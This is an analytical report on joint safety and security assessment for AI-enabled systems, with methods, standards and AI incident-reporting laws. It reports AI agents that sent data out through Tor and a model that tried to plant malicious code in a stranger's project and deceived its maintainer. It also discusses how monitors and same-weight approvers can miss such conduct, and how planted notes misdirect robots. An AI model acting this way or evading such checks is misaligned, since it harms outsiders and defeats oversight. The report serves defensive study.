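The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit insiders. They give each employee only the access the job requires, have a second person approve dangerous actions, keep records, and can cancel an account immediately. They can do all this without knowing whether the insider is malicious, careless or acting for somebody else. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes, including tighter limits on internet access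 and monitoring during tests.

The comparison with employees is weaker in other respects. Employers rely partly on the fear of dismissal or prison, and it is unclear what would deter a model. They also interview people, but Mythos 5's answers predicted its actions poorly. One employee's dishonesty doesn't usually mean that the others are dishonest, but every copy of a model has the same weights. If a second copy has to approve the first one's actions, both may accept the same bad justification, so the approval adds much less protection than a second person's would.

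Insider programmes also mainly protect the employer. In this incident, the agents didn't try to attack UK AISI's own systems, which were unharmed, and the people at risk were outside the organisation. An organisation that treats its agents as insiders therefore still needs a hazard analysis that covers people outside it, and has to decide which of them an agent should be able to contact.

### Trade-offs inside a model

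A developer can make an image classifier harder to fool by training it on pictures that an attacker has altered. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues did this with a standard set of small photographs. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 95% to 87%, while its accuracy under a strong attack rose from about 4% to 46%. These figures illustrate the trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy, though later methods have improved on them.

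Which classifier makes fewer mistakes depends on how many of its pictures come from an attacker. Let *q* be that share. The hardened classifier loses about 8 percentage points on ordinary pictures and gains about 42 on attacked ones, so it does better overall when

0.42*q* > 0.08(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above roughly 16%. Few cameras face that many attacks. A safety engineer who counts average errors would therefore probably choose the ordinary classifier, and a security engineer who plans for the worst case would choose the hardened one. Counting errors isn't enough to decide, though, because an attacker can choose the moment at which an error does the most damage.

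Developers face a similar choice about openness. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for dangerous behaviour that the developer missed, but it also lets them practise attacks in private or remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. The two sides of the July investigation compromised on access to their transcripts. A small number of researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read them in full, a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details, and METR, an independent evaluator, received access for its own review.

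### Measures that serve both aims

Logging helps with both safety and security because a record of what a system did is useful whatever caused the incident. UK AISI discovered its incident when ordinary security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then found the malicious code by reading the agents' records. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so general monitoring had missed it for up to three days.

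Stored records also let an organisation look for earlier cases. When Anthropic searched for more incidents like its own four, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a reviewer that is itself a Claude model might accept the same excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem justified.

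Limits on access are more dependable because they don't require anyone to interpret the model's reasoning. An agent that can reach only the sites it needs can't send malicious code to a stranger, whether it misunderstood its task, chose a forbidden shortcut or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. If a company records everything its agents do as a safety measure, it also has to protect the logs, because they may contain private conversations, passwords and working attack code that attackers would want to steal.

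## What research covers, and the methods that assess both together

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for assessing safety and security together, but have rarely tested whether they find the important dangers. Most of the methods also date from a time when programmers specified everything a machine's software did.

### Many methods, few tests

*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review from ETH Zurich, covers 213 publications on how safety and security affect each other and found that the number of such publications has risen sharply. Researchers studied how security affects safety much more often than the reverse. They also concentrated on harm and conflict, and paid little attention to measures that serve both aims. One such measure, described by Brüngger, Müller and colleagues in *Safety, Security, and Information Security* (2026), is restricting access to a hospital's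 sterile areas, which protects patients and keeps intruders out.

Earlier reviews found a similar imbalance. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević selected 33 papers from 13,711 search results for 2012 to 2017 in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*. None of the 33 looked only at how safety affects security. Of the 68 methods in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, 30 aim at safety, 6 at security and 32 at both.

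Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*, seem to report the opposite, since they describe security-based safety analysis as scarce. But they call a security method "safety-based" if its inventors adapted it from a safety method, which doesn't show whether it examines safety's effect on security or the reverse. The imbalance is probably real, though the exact counts depend on how reviewers label each method. It matters in practice because engineers who think of security only as a source of accidents have little reason to look for attacks like the one Podder and colleagues found, which works only because an operator follows a safety procedure.

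There is much less evidence about whether the methods work. Of Lisova's 33 papers, 15 included a case study, 12 a worked example and 5 only a sketch, and one reported an empirical study. Five of the 33 came from industry. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods and found no large case study for any of them, although there are many large studies of safety alone and of security alone. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) found seven methods that had been applied to at least one real or example control system. Only one of the seven covered the last stage of an assessment, in which engineers compare the risk with a target and decide whether to act.

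Comparisons between methods are rarer still. Sun and colleagues reviewed 19 methods and mention one study that compared two approaches, one that traces uncontrolled flows of energy and information through a system and one that examines the system's commands. That study's researchers judged the two about equally complete for about the same effort. Sun and colleagues want more such experiments.

A harder test would be to give analysts the design of a real system that an attacker later damaged, without telling them what happened, and count how many found the attacker's route. Chockalingam and colleagues mention a suitable case, an attack on the trams of Łódź in Poland that derailed four of them and injured 12 people. But the reviews describe no test like this. Kolb and colleagues list Stuxnet among the applications of one method, but drawing a famous attack afterwards only shows that the method's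 diagrams can represent it, not that an analyst would have thought of it beforehand.

### Models, demonstrations and measurements

Some research models how an attack could lead to harm, some demonstrates that it can, and some measures how often it does. Readers can easily mistake a large body of one kind of research for a large body of another.

The methods in these reviews are all models. For *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020) selected 95 publications on modelling safety and security alone. Little of this work concerns AI. Lisova's table of application areas lists cars, railways, air traffic, nuclear plants, medical devices and smart homes, but no machine-learning systems. Sun and colleagues discuss AI mainly as a tool that could help analysts.

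This has begun to change. *SAMD* (2026) describes a tool that helps analysts find ways false data could mislead medical devices that use machine learning. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that run software tools, and draws on an established method of hazard analysis. But there are only a handful of these papers, compared with hundreds about conventional systems.

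AI accounts for a much larger share of the demonstrations. Researchers have misdirected robots, vehicles and chatbots with signs, notes and altered images, though these demonstrations usually end at a wrong command or a failed task, under conditions the researchers chose. Whole surveys now cover such attacks. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that an attacker can manipulate a model's inputs, the model itself or the results its tools return, to cause an unsafe action or hide a physical fault. People who study these attacks also know the older methods. Feng and colleagues, for example, cite attack trees and the functional safety standard IEC 61508 alongside jailbreaks of robots.

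Measurements of real harm are the scarcest kind of research, and the good ones concern ordinary computers. Neprash and colleagues estimated deaths from ransomware in hospitals, and Ginter and colleagues count attacks that stop factories. For AI, a search of six incident databases found six confirmed attacks and no physical injury. There is little support for concluding from demonstrations that attacks on AI hurt people all the time, or from the databases that they never do.

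### STPA-Sec

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), it assumes that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed, rather than with a broken part. In 2013 Leveson and William Young extended STPA to cover attacks and called the result STPA-Sec.

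In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot carries crates along aisles where people also walk. A learned model uses camera images to decide where to drive, and a separate stop function halts the robot when something gets too close.

The analysts start with the losses that the owner won't accept, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the robot moving towards somebody in its path. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. For each command they ask four questions:

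- What if nobody gives it when it is needed?
- What if somebody gives it when it is dangerous?
- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if it ends too soon or lasts too long?

The command "drive forward" is dangerous if a person is ahead, and "release the stop" is dangerous if it comes before that person has left. The analysts ask how each dangerous command could come about, whether by accident or attack. For example, the model may have missed the person, or a visitor may have left a note on a shelf to mislead the model. The analysts then produce a list of constraints, such as that the robot must not move while anything is within two metres of it, whatever the model commands.

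Kolb and colleagues give an example of the kind of problem this finds. Someone turns the lock on a door while it is open. The door can no longer close, so a burglar can walk in, even though the lock works perfectly and nobody has attacked it.

The main advantage of STPA-Sec is that the team doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is. The team can also begin before there is a detailed design. However, Lisova and colleagues note that Young and Leveson's version covers losses of integrity and availability but not confidentiality, so it might miss the theft of the warehouse's customer records. When other researchers tried the method on a car, they found its guidance on deliberate causes unclear. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, conclude from that case that the method suits the early concept stage but isn't enough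 alone. A later version, STPA-SafeSec, maps the diagram onto the real equipment, so penetration testers can see which parts to attack first.

*Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) describes a trial in which Dstl, a British government defence laboratory, had a contractor build a tool that combines STPA with threat modelling and the study of human error. The contractor used the tool for about a week on planned software for tracking a military drone's deliveries, and wrote 57 requirements, 8 of them about security. Dstl had listed in advance the points it hoped to see. The requirements covered 69% of the points about equipment, half of those about training and none of those about doctrine. Dstl thinks better access to defence experts and better time management would have raised these figures considerably. The trial used one contractor and tested no rival method, so it can't show whether STPA did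 better than an ordinary meeting would have.

The team's requirement that the drone should detect false satellite positioning signals deserves more attention than the trial's percentages. The requirement was sensible, but the project covered only the software, not the drone, so meeting it was someone else's responsibility and it could easily have been overlooked.

A learned model makes some of these steps harder. Almost any words or shapes in front of the camera could make the warehouse robot's model issue a dangerous command, so analysts can't list every cause. If the model writes its own plans, there may be no fixed list of commands to go through either. The two-metre constraint still applies because it doesn't depend on what caused the command.

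*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers do hazard analysis. It found that the tool could call the language model without logging the call, email a report that still had unresolved errors, or attribute two documents to different versions of the model without anyone noticing. An attacker could also steer the whole analysis by altering the system description. Nearly all of these hazards lie in the records, approvals and inputs around the model, where engineers can fix them. The method reveals much less about what the model itself will do.

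### FMVEA

Failure mode and effects analysis is an older method in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail. *Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis* (FMVEA), which Schmittner and others published in 2014, adds attacks to that list. Chockalingam and colleagues report that engineers have applied FMVEA to wireless software updates for cars, an engine test stand and a train control system.

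Working from a list of the system's parts, the analysts write down how each part could fail or how someone could attack it, along with the consequences and their severity. They then identify the cause, rate its likelihood, and multiply likelihood by severity to get a risk number. Two rows for the warehouse robot, with invented ratings, might look like this:

| Part | What goes wrong | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Risk number |
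|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Misses a person in poor light | Robot drives at them | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Planning model | Obeys a planted note | Robot drives at a person | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The likelihood of an attack is the sum of four ratings: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capability, how easily the attacker can reach the system, and how unusual the system is. The planted note might score 2, 1, 3 and 2, for a total of 8.

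Adding the ratings can give very different situations the same score. A determined attacker trying to reach a robot in a locked building might get 3 + 2 + 1 + 2, for a total of 8. A bored visitor standing next to an exposed robot, with no particular wish to hurt anyone, might get 1 + 2 + 3 + 2, which is also 8. An attack needs both a motive and an opportunity, so a very low rating for either should reduce the total much more than addition allows.

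The last column also makes the rows look more comparable than they are. The rating for poor light could come from thousands of hours of driving, while the rating for the note is an opinion. Like CVSS scores, the risk numbers can help a team decide what to discuss first, but not whether the robot is safe enough.

FMVEA is also limited to single causes, as Lisova and colleagues point out. A row can describe a planted note or a broken stop function, but not an attacker who plants the note after disabling the stop. But the table is easy to update, because analysts can reuse most of the old rows when someone discovers a new vulnerability.

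That advantage shrinks when the system includes a learned component. The row "misses a person" covers every combination of lighting, clothing and posture in which the model fails, and nobody has a complete list of them. Retraining may fix some of these failures and introduce others, so analysts can't assume that the row's earlier rating is still right.

### Attack-fault trees

FMVEA can't analyze combinations of causes, so engineers who need that analysis often use tree-based methods. Half of the 14 methods that Kolb and colleagues compared combine fault trees with attack trees.

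An attack-fault tree has the accident at the top and its possible causes below, including both failures and attack steps. Where branches meet, a gate shows how they combine. An AND gate passes the failure upwards only if everything beneath it happens, and an OR gate passes it if anything beneath it happens. Analysts can use the tree to find the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident. A set with only one event is a warning, because that fault or attack can cause the accident alone. If the analysts have a probability for every event at the bottom, they can also calculate the probability of the accident.

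Safety and security engineers calculate OR gates differently. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. In a fault tree, either may happen by chance, so the probability of at least one is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28. In an attack tree, the attacker picks the route more likely to succeed, so the probability is 0.2. Anyone who merges the trees has to decide which rule applies at each OR gate. Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping a probability for accidents, a rating for attacks and a pair of values for sets of events that contain both, but this leaves the system's owner without a total to compare with a target.

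In 2017, Kumar and Stoelinga presented a more elaborate version that records the order, cost and duration of an attacker's steps. Analysts can use it to work out, for example, how likely an attack is to succeed within a given budget.

Trees that engineers draw by hand tend to stay small. The largest one in Kolb's comparison had 24 gates. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Pekaric, Groner and colleagues built a program that adds attacks to a hand-drawn fault tree. Their example is a drone that searches fields for hidden animals before the harvest and might fly into a person. Experts drew a fault tree with 9 gates for this accident. The program then searched a public database of about 272,400 known software flaws and found 77 that affected the relevant parts of the system. It attached the matching attacks, which brought the tree to 814 gates.

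The program also needs a probability for each attack. It takes this from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw. If the score is *e*, the program sets the rate of successful attacks to

λ = −ln(1 − *e*) / 30 days.

A flaw with a score of 0.1 gets a rate of about 0.0035 a day, or one successful attack in roughly 285 days. However, the score covers exploitation of the flaw anywhere in the world, not attacks on this drone in particular. Pekaric and colleagues also describe the score as covering the first 12 months after a flaw becomes public, but the formula spreads it over 30 days. Using 12 months would reduce every attack rate to about a twelfth.

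They acknowledge this weakness and advise using the results only to compare versions of the same system. Seven researchers who attended a workshop on the program mostly agreed that it was relevant, but six were neutral on whether it was applicable. One of them asked, "Do we then want to rely on these calculated figures?" The figures may be good enough for comparing two versions of the drone's software, but surely not for deciding whether the drone should be allowed to fly over people.

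Learned components cause a further problem for automatically generated trees. The database lists flaws in particular software versions. A model's tendency to obey a printed sign isn't that kind of flaw, so the program would leave it out unless somebody added it by hand.

### The warehouse robot as a tree

The tree for the warehouse robot is small enough to work through by hand. The accident at the top is the robot striking a person, which can happen only if the robot drives at the person and the stop function fails. The robot may drive at the person because its perception misses them or because it obeys an instruction that an attacker has planted in the camera's view. All three figures are invented.

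| Event | Invented chance each time a person is in the way |
|---|---|
| Perception misses the person | 1 in 1,000 |
| The robot obeys a planted instruction, if there is one | 0.3 |
| The stop function fails | 1 in 10,000 |

Without an attacker, the robot has a 0.001 chance of driving at the person, and the stop function has a 0.0001 chance of failing. The chance of a strike is therefore 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. A planted instruction raises the chance that the robot drives at the person to about 0.3. The stop function is still just as likely to fail, so the chance of a strike rises to 0.3 × 0.0001, or about 3 in 100,000.

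If the stop function runs on the same computer as the model and the attacker can switch it off, the stop fails every time and the chance of a strike is 0.3.

| | Separate stop function | Stop function the attacker can disable |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Attack | 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 |

The two designs are equally safe until somebody attacks, when one becomes 10,000 times more dangerous, so an ordinary safety test wouldn't reveal the difference. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, warns that an attacker may be able to produce any pattern of unlikely events on purpose, as the intruder did with the reactor's safeguards. Kolb and colleagues note that attack-fault trees treat all the events at the bottom as independent, so analysts have to add any link between the planted instruction and the stop function themselves.

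Buying a better stop function doesn't help much if the attacker has even a small chance of disabling it. If that chance is 1 in 100, the stop fails in about 1% of attacks, and the chance of a strike is about 0.003. Making the stop ten times more reliable against ordinary faults lowers the chance of a strike by less than 1%. The money would be better spent on making the stop harder for attackers to reach.

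A real stop function would need its own sensor, its own way to cut the motors, and no connection through which the model or the network could override it. The separate sensor also matters for accidents that involve no attacker, as it did for the reactor's alarm. If the stop and the model shared a camera, the chance of such an accidental strike could rise from 1 in 10 million to as much as 1 in 1,000.

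The owner can estimate most of the inputs. Tests in the warehouse can show how often perception misses people, and the maker of the stop function can estimate how often it fails. The 0.3 is harder to estimate because a clever attacker will choose the most persuasive wording. In Samarakoon's experiments, some notes never worked and one worked 80% of the time. But a tester can at least try many notes and use the worst result as the estimate.

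Nobody knows in what share of encounters an attacker has planted something. As with the reactor's attack rate, the owner can only work out how much it matters. If the robots meet people 100,000 times a year, accidents alone cause one strike a century. With a separate stop function, attackers would have to interfere with about 1 encounter in 300, or nearly one a day, to double that risk. If attackers can disable the stop, they need to interfere with only 1 encounter in 3 million, or one every 30 years.

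One attack a day is possible, because a sign that stays up in a busy aisle could affect many encounters, but an owner who walks the aisles regularly could probably rule it out. No owner could rule out one attack in 30 years. A separate guard therefore lowers the risk and also makes the decision depend much less on the attack rate, which nobody knows.

The argument works because a warehouse robot is safe when it stands still. It would be weaker for a drone in flight.

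### Separate assessments with agreed points of exchange

The result for the robot depended on whether an attacker can disable the stop function. The safety engineer needs to know this, and the security engineer is likely to know it. They could do one assessment together, or do separate assessments and tell each other what matters.

There are reasonable arguments both for analysing safety and security together and for analysing them separately. Lisova and colleagues expect a joint analysis to need fewer rounds of correction, but warn that it may take longer than two separate ones and would force companies to change more of what they do. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* cites the objection that merging the techniques weakens developers' understanding of the system, so they miss some risks. The survey also says that merged methods tend to produce fewer conflicts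 between safety and security. No experiment seems to have settled which approach is better.

Johnson and Kelly favour two separate assessments over a joint one, mostly because of how organisations work. Safety teams are often large and well established, while security teams are small and can't attend every meeting. A single risk number for both would lose too much information about what each team is unsure of. Major security patches can also arrive faster than anyone could redo a joint analysis. In their alternative, called independent co-assurance, each team keeps its own experts and methods, but both build their arguments on the same principles and agree in advance on synchronisation points where they exchange particular information.

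For the warehouse robot, the safety team would present the hazards it found and the assumptions behind its numbers, including that the stop function is separate. The security team would present the attack routes it found and might reply that the stop's controller accepts software updates over the warehouse network. The safety team would then know that its 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't apply during an attack. Neither team would have to learn the other's methods. The output would be two linked arguments, with a record of which claims in one depend on the other.

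The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a non-profit association of safety engineers, has turned this approach into practical guidance. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) sets out how to build a joint argument throughout a system's life, from first concept to disposal. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* reported in 2025 that it was still developing guidance on how to evaluate risks that involve both safety and security, and that it had paused its work on matching the two fields' terms. Engineers therefore have advice on when to talk to each other, but less on how to evaluate a risk when one team has a failure rate and the other has a list of attack routes.

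There is also little evidence that co-assurance works. In a doctoral thesis, Johnson evaluated part of the framework through case studies and found that it had "some utility" in showing how the two fields' concepts relate and where an organisation has gaps. *Cyber Security Advisory* found growing interest in co-assurance, but no useful tools or practice yet for the Secure by Design approach in British defence.

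Teams that agree to meet at design reviews assume that the system changes little in between, but a learned model may change often. If a supplier updates the robot's model every month and the teams meet twice a year, most updates will go into service without either team reviewing them. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* says that testing a model before use isn't enough, because conditions change and attackers adapt, and it recommends monitoring during operation. Only 3 of the 19 older methods that Sun and colleagues reviewed can assess risk while a system is running.

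The teams could make every model update a synchronisation point, but a small security team would soon fall behind. A named person also has to be responsible for testing whether the new version obeys planted notes. Otherwise each team may leave the test to the other, because the security team may see a problem with the robot's behaviour and the safety team may see an attack. The separate stop function makes the schedule easier to keep. As long as the model can't overrule that function, a new version can change how often the robot needs to stop but can't affect its ability to stop.

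## How standards and laws divide and join safety and security

Customers and regulators expect companies to follow particular standards in their assessments, and most of these standards cover either safety or security. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* counts over 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that bear on AI in machines, most of which predate such systems. Laws also raise the question of whether anyone has to report a security violation as a safety matter.

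### Two standards for a plant, two for a car

The reactor's safety engineer follows IEC 61508, the functional safety standard that defines safety integrity levels. The security engineer follows IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. Under one part of the series, available as Singapore Standards' *SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026), engineers divide a plant into zones and the conduits that connect them, assess the risk for each, and set a target security level.

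Both standards have levels that go up to 4, so the two scales are easy to confuse. A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a function may fail. A security level describes the attacker that a zone should withstand, from someone who breaks a rule by accident at level 1 to a well-funded specialist with a strong motive at level 4. A safety controller that almost never breaks down can still have a default password, so a buyer can't infer its security level from a SIL 3 label.

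If a hazard analysis under IEC 61508 finds that an attack is reasonably foreseeable, engineers should analyse the security threats, and the standard refers them to IEC 62443 for guidance. IEC 62443, in turn, requires engineers to put safety equipment in its own zone or treat everything in the same zone as safety-related. Security measures also must not stop a safety function from working. At the reactor, that would favour letting anyone in the control room stop the feed without logging in.

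Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. Both require the company to keep safety and security staff in contact. Early in a security assessment under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the damage an attack could do to safety, finances, privacy and the operation of the car. They take the safety rating from the severity scale in ISO 26262, which runs from no injuries to fatal ones.

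The rest of the safety rating doesn't carry over to security so easily. ISO 26262 combines severity with controllability (how well the driver could cope) and exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous). A fault that would probably kill someone, and that the driver could hardly do anything about, gets the mildest rating, A, if the dangerous situation is very rare and the strictest, D, if it is common. But an attacker can wait for the rare situation, so a fault that needs only A-grade protection when it happens by chance may need D-grade protection when someone can cause it deliberately.

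### The protected "security environment"

A plant owner who buys both industrial standards still has to work out how to apply them together. IEC (2019) explains how in a technical report, TR 63069. Its main idea is the "security environment", defined as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security engineers create this environment, and safety engineers then work inside it.

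In *IEC TR 63069*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) reduces the method in that technical report to four steps. Engineers assess the security risks and choose measures against them, call the collection of measures the security environment, do the hazard analysis on the assumption that cybersecurity is assured, and then build the system as usual. Ladkin objects that the report contains no instruction to check whether the security assessment was complete, so the safety analysis can depend on an untested assumption.

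In an exchange with Ricque (2018) in *"Protected" Environments*, he gives the example of a turbine in one building and its control computer in another. The separation limits the damage if the turbine flies apart. Cables run between the two through a repeater, a device that boosts the signal. If engineers assume a security environment, they will protect the messages against noise with a cyclic redundancy check but see no need to encrypt them. An employee who can get at the repeater can then change the commands on their way to the turbine.

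Ladkin asked the list whether anyone knew of a real civilian safety system with an impenetrable security environment. He argued that a standard should describe what engineers can already do, and that if few or no such systems exist, this one describes only what engineers wish they had. Martyn Thomas (2019), replying in the *IEC TR 63069* discussion, agreed that everyone would like such an environment, but said the definition doesn't help anyone build one or prove they have one. Another reply asked how security engineers would know which of their measures might make the system less safe if safety engineers ignore security.

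Ricque, an engineer at the French company Safran, explains that many defenders of this idea work in machinery and manufacturing, where a maker can often put the safety function on separate, dedicated equipment. They think that adding every attack to the hazard analysis would be too complex and expensive. Their opponents think it absurd to analyse a whole car, aircraft or plant as though nobody could attack it. In an earlier exchange, *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, Ricque (2015) agreed with Ladkin that engineers can trace the consequences of an attack and an accident in the same way, but said that including attacks hugely increases the number of possible causes.

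Ladkin is right that someone has to check the assumption, but "impenetrable" is a higher standard than safety engineers apply elsewhere. They also assume that staff will maintain the relief valve, and they manage that assumption by writing it down and inspecting the valve. Ladkin prefers the definition from ETSI, a European standards body, which requires engineers to list the threats and attackers that the environment has to deal with. Using the security levels of IEC 62443, engineers could restate the assumption as "no attacker below level 3 can change the stop function's program". A security engineer can test that, and a safety engineer can work out what happens if it is false.

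If a robot uses a learned model, a planted note can misdirect it without defeating any countermeasure, a problem the 2018 discussion didn't cover. The hazard analysis therefore has to include misleading instructions, even if the security environment works as well as its designers hoped.

Some product standards already depend on the idea. The OPC Foundation's specification for safety messages between industrial devices requires the finished installation to have a suitable security environment and a threat analysis under IEC 62443, but its compliance tests don't cover security. That is reasonable because a component's maker can't know where it will be installed, but it leaves the security work to whoever assembles the plant. For machine builders, BSI's *Safety of machinery* offers more specific guidance on using IEC 62443 where an attack could bypass a safety function.

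### What the AI documents add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the main international document on functional safety and AI. It sorts uses of AI by their role in safety. A model may be part of a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect one indirectly, or be separated well enough that it can't affect one. The warehouse robot's planning model affects the stop function indirectly, because bad plans mean the robot needs to stop more often.

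The report also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, need extra methods, or have no adequate way to assess it. Resistance to malicious inputs is one of the properties they should consider. Feng and colleagues see the report as a decisive break with the old separation of safety and security, but that seems too strong, since a technical report contains no requirements and this one covers attacks as one topic among many. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

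The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect the robot's safety. It therefore covers an intruder raising the robot's speed limit but not a thief copying its production data. This scope is sensible for a safety standard, but the data still has to be protected by other means.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise owners to consider whether they need AI in the plant, keep a person responsible for its decisions, and have a way to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. If a model only needs plant data, they prefer that the plant send the data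 out, so that the model has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the model then has no direct route to a valve, though an operator may still act on the model's bad advice. In this voluntary guidance, the security agencies treat physical safety as part of their job.

### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity*. The regulation treats some security violations as safety matters. Under "protection against corruption", a machine's maker must ensure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, can't create a hazard. The maker must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental and deliberate changes, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention. A related rule requires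 control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazard.

The consultancy IBF Solutions describes a European standard, EN 50742, that gives makers one way to meet these rules. The standard covers only outside interference with a machine's control functions, particularly its safety functions, rather than IT security in general.

Other safety rules in the regulation also affect security. The European Union requires machines to stay safe if their network connection fails or comes back, which also protects people when an attacker cuts the connection. Automated machines must have a port for diagnostic equipment. An attacker might use that port, so the maker has to make sure that nobody can cause a hazard through it.

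The rule on corruption hardly covers the planted note, because the note isn't a connected device and doesn't change any software or stored data. The rule on malicious attempts fits much better, provided that the maker could reasonably have foreseen the note. After so many published experiments, it would be hard to argue that the maker couldn't have.

The EU's AI Act deals with this kind of attack more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust against errors and faults, and secure against people who try to change how they behave. Its security requirements specifically cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article therefore covers both accidents and attacks, but it doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date moved from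 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The same regulation took machinery out of most of the AI Act, so Article 15 won't apply directly to a factory robot. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it, which will be true if the Commission finishes on time and neither the Parliament nor the member states object. Until those requirements apply, a new robot has to meet the rules on corruption and malicious attempts but no requirement written specifically for learned models.

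Even after 2028, the AI requirements will cover only high-risk systems, which generally means safety components in products that need an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only helps with convenience, performance or automation, unless its failure would endanger someone. The maker of the warehouse robot could argue that a failure of the planning model endangers nobody, because the separate stop function would halt the robot. If authorities accept this, the safest design will fall outside the AI requirements. That is mostly a good incentive, but the most important claim in the maker's paperwork would then be that the stop function is independent, and someone else should probably check it.

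### Stolen weights in Europe, California and New York

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models differ because nobody knows in advance which machines will use them. In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers both subjects together. Developers who follow it assess severe risks such as help with weapons and loss of control, limit how the model can behave, and protect its weights from outsiders and insiders.

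The chapter also calls for developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The first report is due within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the weights, within 10 days for a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A breach counts as a serious incident even if nobody gets hurt, whether a thief or the model itself copied the weights out of the developer's systems.

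California took the opposite view of theft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four events:

- unauthorized access to the weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage
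- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer that discovers someone has stolen its weights therefore has nothing to report under this definition until somebody gets hurt. Even one minor injury is then enough, since "bodily injury" has no minimum. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the injury condition. The law does address security before a theft, by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. But a thief may take months to misuse a stolen model, and an early report would give the state time to prepare. An injury condition suits faulty machines much better than theft, because people often discover a machine's fault when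 it hurts someone.

New York now uses nearly the same definition as California. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's law counted theft of model weights, unauthorized access and unauthorized use as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists California's four events almost word for word.

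The two states still differ on timing and scope. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such express limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

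Probably neither state's definition would have covered the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's project, because nobody was injured and the model deceived the project's maintainer rather than the model's own developer.

### One crushed hand, several reports

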